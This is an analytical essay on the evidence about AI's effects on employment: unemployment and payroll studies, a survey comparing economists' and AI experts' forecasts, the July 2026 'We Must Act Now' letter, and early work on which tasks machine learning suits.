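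*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that other executives softened their forecasts in mid-2026. Sam Altman said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had said in February that AI would fully automate white-collar tasks, including those of lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. In June he explained that he expected AI to help people complete their tasks, not to replace their roles. His February statement was about tasks rather than jobs, but if AI fully automates a task, people have little of it left to do with AI's help.

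Technologists have never all been alarmed about AI's effect on jobs. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* that stories of mass unemployment are irresponsible and should stop. By contrast, Chicago Booth Review quotes Musk predicting that, if AI turns out well, "probably none of us will have a job".

### Anthropic's head of economics

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X called "Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?", giving his own views rather than the company's. The AI Daily Brief's podcast *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) reads out much of the text. McCrory wrote that AI had caused "no material increase in the unemployment rate to date". The rate was 4.2% in June, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the share of people of prime working age who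 had jobs was close to its highest in decades.

McCrory thinks any large effect on jobs should be visible by now, because about 20% of firms use AI, and AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But most firms that use AI still use it lightly, which weakens this argument.

His more important evidence updates Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, which he and Maxim Massenkoff published in March 2026. They combined the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A task counts in full if people mostly hand it over to Claude at work, and half if they mostly do it together with Claude. Someone who spends 30% of the week on tasks of the first kind and 20% on the second has a score of 40%. Computer programmers scored 75% and data-entry workers 67%, while about 30% of workers scored zero.

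Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose exposure score was zero. They found that the gap in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. McCrory got the same result with newer data in July.

A comparison like this can miss small effects. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. The most exposed quarter of American workers is roughly 40 million people, so AI could have put up to about 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it.

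It would detect the crisis Amodei described. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs were laid off, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, for the national rate to reach 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, about two-thirds of the workers in that tenth would have to lose their jobs and find no others. No job losses close to that scale had occurred by mid-2026.

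The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of what happens to new graduates. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never had one doesn't appear in any occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2% of them started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and this rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This drop was only just statistically significant, and it didn't appear among older workers.

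McCrory argues that unemployment hasn't risen because AI so far makes skilled people more productive instead of replacing them. No occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue has all its tasks handled by Claude, and over seven months of data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, people with more expertise consistently got better results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports another of his examples. After adopting programming agents, developers wrote 10 to 20 times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software, and people used the resulting apps no more than before. Testing, design and product decisions evidently slowed releases. This helps explain why programmers still have work, but if customers don't want more software, companies will need fewer programmers once AI speeds up those steps too.

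At Harvard in September, McCrory gave more weight to delay. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026) reports him as saying that firms have to make expensive changes to their data and organisation before they benefit much from AI. If AI's weaknesses make human expertise more valuable, employment may hold up until those weaknesses disappear, but if firms just haven't reorganised yet, employment could fall even if AI stops improving.

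Lichtenberg concludes that McCrory's data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario. The data do rule out the fastest version, in which the crisis arrives within a year, but McCrory's July data ended about four years before the scenario's final deadline. McCrory predicted only that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year, so he and Amodei could both be right if unemployment stays low until July 2027 and then climbs.

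His team has also built a model of the US economy around 2030, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers try with their own assumptions. Anthropic, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), says the model leaves out business cycles and possible falls in total demand. That is a serious gap in a forecast of unemployment, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more job losses.

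### Young workers on American payrolls

The evidence of harm is strongest for early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and tracked employment in each group by age.

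Their first version, in August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. By November the figure was 16%. Both estimates compared workers within the same firms, so that company-wide job cuts caused by, for example, high interest rates would not distort the result.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* puts the gap at 19%, with data up to June 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it no longer adjusts for what happened at each firm. By the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points, not six, over the next eleven months.

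The 19% is also easy to mistake for the share of jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap comes from dividing one by the other:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, or 19% below where employment would be if it had kept pace

Almost half of the gap therefore reflects growth in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers mainly hired fewer young people. Dismissals did not rise much, and base pay barely changed.

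The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at written knowledge, which is much of what a graduate brings to a first job, and worse at what people learn through experience.

They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they have tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. It also remains when they account for interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. They found the same when they accounted for remote work, partly with the data that Lambert and Schindler had used to argue that remote work explains the decline in hiring. The gap was also not just the end of a pandemic hiring boom, since the exposed occupations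 had already returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022.

There are also good reasons for doubt. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. It also shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education each occupation requires. That could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is replacing what they learned, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the estimates comparing people within firms, which made the study famous, now depend more on how they set up the calculation.

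### Denmark, the mix of jobs, and wages

Danish evidence is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the gap. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. According to the summary of their findings in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers directly, firms that use it should have cut young workers' jobs more than firms that don't.

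Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale University studied the American workforce as a whole. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they report that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI have barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and that unemployed people are no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The Budget Lab's monthly updates still showed no disruption in early March 2026, according to the newsletter *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?*. According to a Brookings review, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

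The evidence on wages is conflicting. A 2026 study by Davis, reported by Karger and colleagues, found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 but wages there have not fallen. In contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from Apollo, used Anthropic's data on AI use in 321 occupations and found no effect on employment but 6.7% lower real wage growth in the exposed occupations after 2023. The effect on wages was largest for low earners and not significant for top earners.

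Average wages in a sector can hold steady even when the job market for beginners is weak. Suppose a firm has five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000, an average of $75,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $81,000, though nobody has had a raise. Davis's result is therefore compatible with the payroll data. Edlich and Slok's finding is harder to interpret, because low-paid Americans had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and some of the later slowdown may be the end of those raises.

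### Why the studies disagree

These researchers measured different outcomes for different people, so some of the conflict is only apparent.

| Study | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unemployment among workers with high and zero exposure | People who have never had a job or have stopped looking |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment by age and exposure at a fixed set of firms | Hiring by new firms |
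| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers whose employers have and have not adopted AI | Effects that reach firms without AI |
| Gimbel and colleagues | The mix of occupations across the economy | Young people losing ground within an occupation |
| Davis | Employment and wages by sector | Changes in who earns the average wage |

The Current Population Survey covers between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people a month. If one in twelve is aged 22 to 25, each of five exposure groups contains only about 800 young workers, too few to measure a modest decline in employment reliably. ADP's sample has 250,000 to 350,000 workers of that age, but it may still be biased because its firms tend to be larger than average.

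The sharpest disagreement is between the Danish and American results, and it depends on how AI affects firms that don't use it. Such a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI soon, or because a rival with AI is taking its customers. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would then understate AI's effect. Comparing occupations can overstate it, because anything else that hurts office jobs will look like an effect of AI. Denmark and the United States also have different labour laws and institutions, so both results could be right.

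Brookings describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job adverts in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. McCrory says that from 2022 the United States had its largest labour market slowdown outside a recession, with little hiring and few layoffs, which is hardest on young people looking for a first job.

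Company statements don't resolve this because, as Brookings points out, a chief executive can announce AI-related layoffs with more pride than layoffs caused by overhiring during the pandemic.

### What each side can infer

Economists can fairly say that the data show no general loss of jobs. Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that researchers comparing jobs, places and people more and less affected by AI have mostly found no meaningful differences. This fits the forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the IMF, which both expected only a small increase in unemployment. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts those forecasts with Amodei's.

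The calm data would also fit a large shock that hasn't arrived yet. Brookings calls even the best current findings "weak signals about the future", because the technology is still spreading and improving. Molly Kinder of Brookings, who wrote the Budget Lab study with Gimbel, still expects a long, hard "messy middle", according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*.

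Technologists can point to the widening gap for young workers, which appears where people use AI to automate tasks. If AI were starting to replace workers, one would also expect employers to stop hiring before they started firing. But the same pattern would appear if employers were cautious for other reasons, and the Danish result suggests that some were. So neither a bad job market for graduates nor a low unemployment rate in 2026 can settle whether Amodei's forecast is right.

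The forecast runs to May 2030. In the recession of 2007–2009, unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in about two years. Assuming a starting rate of 4%, unemployment could stay there until the end of 2027, then rise at that speed and still reach 10% by May 2030. To reach 20% by then, it would have to start rising now, and nearly twice as fast.

The other part of Amodei's forecast would also require the trend to accelerate. If the gap for young workers in ADP's data keeps widening by four points every eleven months, it will be about 36% in May 2030, well short of the half he forecast, even if AI causes all of it. Trends like this are a poor guide, though, when AI is improving quickly.

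### Data that would count against each view

Low unemployment in May 2030 would contradict Amodei's forecast, but if employers had barely used AI for entry-level work, only his timing would have been wrong. The evidence against his theory would be much stronger if AI reliably did most of that work and the people who used to do it had found comparable jobs. High unemployment wouldn't prove him right if output were also falling, since that would look like an ordinary recession. In his scenario, unemployment rises most in jobs exposed to AI while the economy grows.

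The view that AI mainly assists workers would be most clearly in doubt if unemployment among exposed workers rose by more than one percentage point relative to other workers. 凤凰网 adds another sign, a fall in the value of human expertise when people work with AI agents. It would also count against this view if the gap spread from 22-year-olds to experienced workers, whose experience is supposed to protect them, or if exposed workers left the labour force.

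The claim that AI is behind the weak market for graduates would be weaker if the gap closed once overall hiring recovered, even as AI kept improving. It would also be weaker if more studies like the Danish one found equal declines at firms with and without AI, particularly where the two groups of firms don't compete for the same customers. If the declines were larger at firms that had adopted AI, and began only after adoption, interest rates would be a much less plausible explanation.

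Some of this evidence will arrive soon. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates the payroll figures by age and exposure to AI on its *Canaries dashboard*. Suleyman's original deadline for automating white-collar tasks falls between February and August 2027, and McCrory's forecast that AI will not noticeably raise unemployment can be checked in July of that year.

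## How far the two groups disagree when asked the same questions

We can't yet tell from employment data whose forecasts are right, but a survey can test whether economists expect smaller effects on jobs only because they expect less capable AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI experts to make forecasts for the same levels of AI capability.

### The survey and its scenarios

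The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first according to what they really expected, and then on the assumption that AI had reached one of three levels by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
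- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. They did not cover adoption, so forecasters had to judge how quickly firms would use these abilities.

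Economists and AI experts gave similar odds to the scenarios for AI progress. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, and AI experts put it at 62%. The median estimate for rapid progress alone was 10% among economists and 15% among AI experts.

Their overall forecasts for 2030 were also almost the same, with growth of 2.5% a year and about 61% of adults in the labour force (working or looking for work). For 2050, AI experts expected slightly faster growth than economists did (3% against 2.5%) and a larger share of adults in the labour force (about 60% against 58%).

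### Forecasts for 2050 after rapid progress

The two groups disagreed more when both assumed rapid progress. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2050. The growth figures are annual averages for 2045–2049, and household income is adjusted for inflation.

| | Recent level | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
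| Unemployment | about 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Both groups expect a large fall in participation, and their forecasts are similar. To estimate how much of the fall is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared economists' forecasts for rapid progress (55%) and slow progress (59.2%). In an adult population of about 270 million, the difference of 4.2 percentage points comes to 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. Some of those people might leave work because they can afford to, as Chandar expects, so "lost" may be the wrong word for some of these jobs.

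AI experts expect more unemployment than economists do. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the AI experts forecast 8% unemployment, below the 10% to 20% that Amodei has warned of.

The largest difference is in growth. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one that grows by 5.3% almost triples. Yet AI experts forecast a lower income for the typical household than economists forecast. They seem to expect a bigger economy in which less of the gain reaches ordinary workers, which would fit their lower forecast for the labour share. But each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so a column may not reflect any one person's views.

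The two groups also differ about what kinds of jobs people will have. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while AI experts expect about 50%. Economists think the share in white-collar jobs will stay at about 20%, and AI experts think it will fall to 18%. When economists ranked occupations by their prospects up to 2030, their rankings had no relationship to the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. The economists evidently don't regard a high score as a sign that an occupation will shrink.

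Disagreement within each group is much larger than the difference between these medians. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more after rapid progress, but another quarter expected 3.1% or less, which is below the median economist's forecast. The middle half of economists forecast participation between 50% and 60%, and the middle half of AI experts between 44% and 61%. Group membership is therefore a weak predictor of how many jobs someone expects AI to eliminate.

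In their written explanations, economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for expecting modest growth, and many cited electricity and personal computers as precedents. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect small effects by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, 20 years after AI is supposed to have surpassed people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues report other reasons that could still apply in 2050, such as an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

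### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Two economists can give different forecasts because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues used variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread around their average, to separate these two reasons.

Suppose you pick one of the scenarios at random, using the economists' odds. You then pick an economist, and finally a number from the range that this economist considers likely in that scenario. If you do this many times, the numbers will vary for four reasons. For economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, the shares are:

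| Why the forecasts vary | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what the effects would be in a given scenario | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about the effects in a given scenario | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

More than half of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. Almost all of the disagreement between economists is about AI's effects. If they disagreed only about those effects, a typical forecast would be about 4.2 percentage points from the average, compared with about 0.3 points if they disagreed only about AI progress.

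The second number is so small because economists think even very capable AI would have a fairly small effect on participation, so disagreement about AI changes the forecast little. A quarter of economists put the chance of rapid progress at about 7% or less, and a quarter at 20% or more. The typical economist expects participation in 2050 to be about three points lower with rapid progress than without it. Raising the chance from 7% to 20% therefore lowers the forecast by only 13% of three points, or about 0.4 points.

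The method can detect disagreement about AI progress when it matters, as an invented example from Karger and colleagues shows. Two forecasters predict economic growth. One puts the chance of rapid AI progress at 40% and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other puts the chance at 10% and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects on growth accounts for only 3%.

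For every outcome the researchers analysed in this way, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for more of the variance in forecasts than disagreement about AI progress. In economists' forecasts of growth in 2050, the shares are 19.4% and 0.3%. For participation, with economists and AI experts combined, they are 51.5% and 0.4%.

The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecasts. It therefore miscounts some disagreement about how fast AI will progress as disagreement about its effects. The error is probably small. Economists' median forecasts of participation in 2050 were 59.2% after slow progress and 57% after moderate progress, so switching between the two would typically move a forecast by about two points. Within the combined scenario, the typical economist's forecast was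 about four points from the average, which is more than this error can explain.

### Cunningham's claim

Cunningham had compared published forecasts in 2025 and come to the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his reading, most economists expected AI to add between 0.1% and 1.5% a year to growth, while most AI insiders expected between 3% and 30%.

Over ten years, an extra 0.1% of growth a year makes the economy 1% larger than it would have been, an extra 1.5% makes it 16% larger, an extra 3% makes it about a third larger, and an extra 30% makes it roughly 14 times as large. Cunningham thought the two sides disagreed much less about AI's present impact, how fast it would spread, and how well it could substitute for human services.

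Some of the forecasts Cunningham lists support him. Anton Korinek co-wrote two of them. One, with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, assumes that AI makes people who do mental work 30% more productive, and Cunningham puts the effect at 2.8% a year. In the other, a model by Korinek and Suh, machines learn to do every task within 20 years and growth reaches about 18%. Korinek could reach both results without changing his mind about economics because he assumed very different AI in each.

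Other forecasts on the list do differ about economics. The 30% growth figure comes from an Epoch AI model in which growth can exceed 20% a year even when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. If every task is necessary, as in Matt Clancy's comparison with an assembly line, automating 30% of them raises output only once, by at most 43%. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The top of Cunningham's range for insiders is therefore higher than at least one of them expects.

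### How both findings can be right

Cunningham studied people who publish forecasts, who may have more striking views than their colleagues. Karger's team surveyed a more ordinary group of 52 AI experts. Twenty-five did policy research, mostly at think tanks, and the other 27 were technical staff at AI companies. The team picked names at random from much longer lists, so the best-known company leaders had little chance of being included. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the team accepts that it may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of AI.

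The economists weren't typical either. Forty-three of the 69 worked on growth or technological change, 24 worked on AI, and two qualified because they were well known. The researchers found many of them through publications on AI, innovation and growth. A labour economist who studies how people cope with losing a job would have qualified only if they had also written about one of those subjects. The survey is therefore a better guide to the views of growth economists than to those of labour economists.

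A second survey came closer to comparing economists with people who study the technology. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts including computer scientists, asked a shorter version of the same questions. The computer scientists gave rapid progress a median chance of 15%, compared with 20% from the panel's economists. But they expected participation to fall further if rapid progress happened, to 50% by 2050 compared with the economists' 55%. A quarter of the computer scientists expected 30% or less.

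The panel's economists were at least as confident as its computer scientists that AI would improve rapidly, but they expected smaller effects from that improvement. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint that economists underestimate AI.

Participants may also have imagined different AI from the same scenario. One person could take "rapid progress" to mean AI that only just meets the description, while another could imagine AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues found that people whose assumptions differed from the scenarios usually expected faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They think this pattern was too consistent to explain much of the disagreement.

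The scenarios also stop in 2030, so to forecast 2050, participants had to guess how AI would develop over the following 20 years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until 2030 might disagree about whether AI then plateaus or becomes able to do everything. The calculation would count this as disagreement about effects, although it is about AI progress. Disagreement about effects accounts for 11.6% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Different expectations of AI after 2030 could explain part of the increase, but not the 2030 result, where disagreement about AI progress again accounts for only 0.2%.

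The survey is therefore good evidence that economists and AI experts would still disagree, especially about growth, if they were given the same description of AI. It is weaker evidence against Cunningham's explanation of the public debate, because the loudest insiders in that debate expect AI well beyond the rapid scenario. Still, economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 rises only from 2.5% to 3.5% when they assume rapid progress. They would have to assume much stronger AI, or change their minds about AI's economic effects, to reach even the middle of Cunningham's range for insiders.

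### Track records

Past accuracy could be a reason to trust one group more than another. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

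Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion in July.

These results are a reason to doubt the odds in the Karger survey. Superforecasters gave the slow-progress scenario a 45% chance, the highest of any group, and economists gave it 39%. Part of that scenario already looks out of date. In it, AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs by 2030, and by November 2026 an AI agent could complete 41% of the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

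But company leaders have a poorer record of forecasting employment than of forecasting AI's abilities or an AI company's revenue, as Altman's admission about entry-level jobs suggests. Economists who expected little change in total employment have been more accurate so far, though the period is short.

Economists could also accept Todd's verdict without becoming much more worried about jobs. Their median forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the odds they gave, imply a labour force participation rate of about 57.6% in 2050. If they ruled out slow progress and thought moderate and rapid progress equally likely, the rate would be 56%. The difference is large, about 4 million people in today's population, but most adults would still be in the labour force.

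### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, economists and technologists signed a joint statement called "We Must Act Now". The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). More than 200 people had signed it when it came out, including 16 Nobel laureates.

ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the four-sentence letter's warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, displacing jobs on a large scale but also greatly raising living standards. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

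Many of the signatories usually disagree with one another. The Decoder lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke alongside Google's Jeff Dean, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's Noam Brown. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen, who favour free markets much more than Stiglitz or Krugman do, are also on the list.

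People could sign the letter without changing their forecasts, because its claims are only about what AI "may" and "could" do. Korinek told Lichtenberg that "we are driving in the fog", and people who expect a small effect could agree with that as easily as people who expect a huge one. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) points out that a month earlier, most of the economists on the *Wall Street Journal* panel had not expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs.

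Acemoglu's signature is the most surprising, given his very low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He also told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. This may not be a change of view. Ten per cent of roughly 160 million American jobs is 16 million, or about 130,000 a month over ten years, which is small next to the normal monthly turnover that Tabarrok describes. The effect on total employment would depend on whether job creation kept up.

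The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign, explaining in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that he wanted to know exactly what the actions would be. He warned that once people agree they must do something, a politician can present almost any policy as that something. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the essay, called this a very fair point. Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, opposed any action, arguing that people have always feared new technology.

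Smith's objection is strong, because Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts who agree about the problem can still disagree about some remedies. About 70% of each group supported retraining for displaced workers, and just over a third supported a universal basic income. But only 14% of economists wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 35% of AI experts and 57% of the public. AI experts were also more likely than economists to support a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI.

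### Whether the groups are converging

Economists and technologists have moved closer on how seriously to take very capable AI. In September 2025 the organisers of the NBER workshop had to ask economists to suspend disbelief. Ten months later, 16 Nobel laureates signed a warning about the same kind of technology. Their signatures should make it easier for other economists to study the subject without seeming credulous to colleagues.

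Economists may also have come to see rapid AI progress as more likely. Their median probability for it was 10% in the main survey and 20% in the February 2026 panel. The panel consisted of different people, with more AI specialists, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. AI experts' estimate also rose, from 15% to 23%, so the gap between the groups hardly changed.

Some of the movement on jobs has come from technologists. Several AI executives softened their forecasts in mid-2026, but Amodei returned to starker warnings in June.

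The two groups show little sign of converging on what very capable AI would do to the economy. In the February panel, the median forecast for economic growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress was 4% among economists and 6% among AI experts, compared with 3.5% and 5.3% in the main survey. The gap was about two percentage points both times.

Karger and colleagues plan to check the forecasts as results come in. The 2030 results may show which individuals forecast best, but they can't do much to settle the groups' dispute, because the median economist and the median AI expert expect almost the same growth and participation that year.

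## Researchers who work across both fields

Some researchers have tried to combine knowledge of AI and labour markets in one study or career. Herbert Simon did this alone. Most others work with someone from the other field, as the economist Carl Frey did with the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, or take a job among people from that field.

### A checklist of what machines can learn

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out to describe which tasks suited machine learning. Mitchell had founded the world's first machine-learning department, according to his employer, Carnegie Mellon University. As Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote in *What can machine learning do?* (2017), people disagreed about where the technology worked well, and so they also disagreed about what it would do to jobs. The two researchers thought a task was suitable if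 it met these conditions:

- It has well-defined inputs and outputs, such as a loan application and the chance of default.
- Large digital sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
- It has clear goals and gives clear feedback.
- It needs no long chains of reasoning that rely on common sense or background knowledge.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some errors are acceptable.
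- The pattern to learn does not change quickly.
- It needs no special dexterity or mobility.

They also listed economic factors that determine what happens to workers once a machine can do a task, including the price elasticity of demand and whether the tasks left to people become more valuable. For example, demand for programmers rose when machines took over calculation.

Their article came with a more detailed rubric of 21 questions for judging a task's "suitability for machine learning". The economist Daniel Rock then helped them extend it slightly and apply it across the American economy. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock describe the extended version, in which raters use a five-point scale to show how far they agree with 23 statements about a piece of work. The researchers applied it to 2,069 work activities from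 O\*NET, the American database of occupations. They hired the raters through a crowdsourcing website. Ten people scored each activity, according to slides titled *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The researchers then used the activity scores to calculate scores for more than 18,000 tasks and 964 occupations.

The average occupation scored 3.47, and economists scored 3.46. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9. Some results look odd, such as a score of 3.89 for undertakers. The scores were almost unrelated to pay.

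Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any contained only suitable ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore wanted the debate to move from automating whole jobs to redesigning them. Suppose ten clerks at a clinic each spend half the week on billing, which software can do, and half with patients. If every job keeps its share of billing, the software saves nothing. If the clinic takes billing out of all ten jobs, the clerks can see twice as many patients, or five clerks can see as many as all ten did before.

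Few jobs were rated wholly suitable partly because of how the researchers measured suitability. They counted how many of an occupation's tasks scored above a cut-off such as the median, and half of all tasks fall below the median by definition. An occupation has about 20 tasks. If each had an even chance of scoring above the median, the odds that all 20 did would be about one in a million. The finding is good evidence that jobs mix different kinds of task, but weak evidence about how much of a job machines could take over.

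Some of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria have held up better than others. They correctly expected machines to do some creative work and handle some conversations with customers, which many people thought were safe from automation. But they also listed long chains of reasoning as an obstacle, and machines have since become much better at those. The economist Alex Imas dates his own change of mind about AI to late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a question step by step, according to *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*).

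Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had limited their list to the methods dominant in 2017, and the 2018 article warned that the rubric would need updating. Rock later worked on one such update, "GPTs are GPTs", as its only author from outside OpenAI.

### What it costs to automate a task

Neil Thompson, who wrote "Expertise" with David Autor, runs FutureTech, an MIT group that studies both whether AI can do a task and what it would cost. A task can suit machine learning and still be cheaper to leave to a person. In a talk recorded in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), Thompson said he had noticed as a doctoral student how much a technology's details matter to its future. He wanted to be able to look ahead as well as describe today's AI. He had also seen people look at an impressive system and immediately conclude that it would soon be everywhere.

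The group's best-known study, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers computer vision and uses a bakery as its introductory example. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food, which a camera and a trained program could do instead. In a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each, that time costs about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

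The study's figures for wages, benefits and engineering can be used to estimate how large a bakery would have to be to justify the system. The checking that one baker does costs about $4,200 a year including benefits, or $19,000 over the system's five-year life, discounted at 5% a year.

| | Full engineering project | Small team, with free data and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
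| Maintaining it for five years | $1,104,000 | $558,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 150 | about 38 |

The first column leaves out data and computing, so the true number of bakers would be higher.

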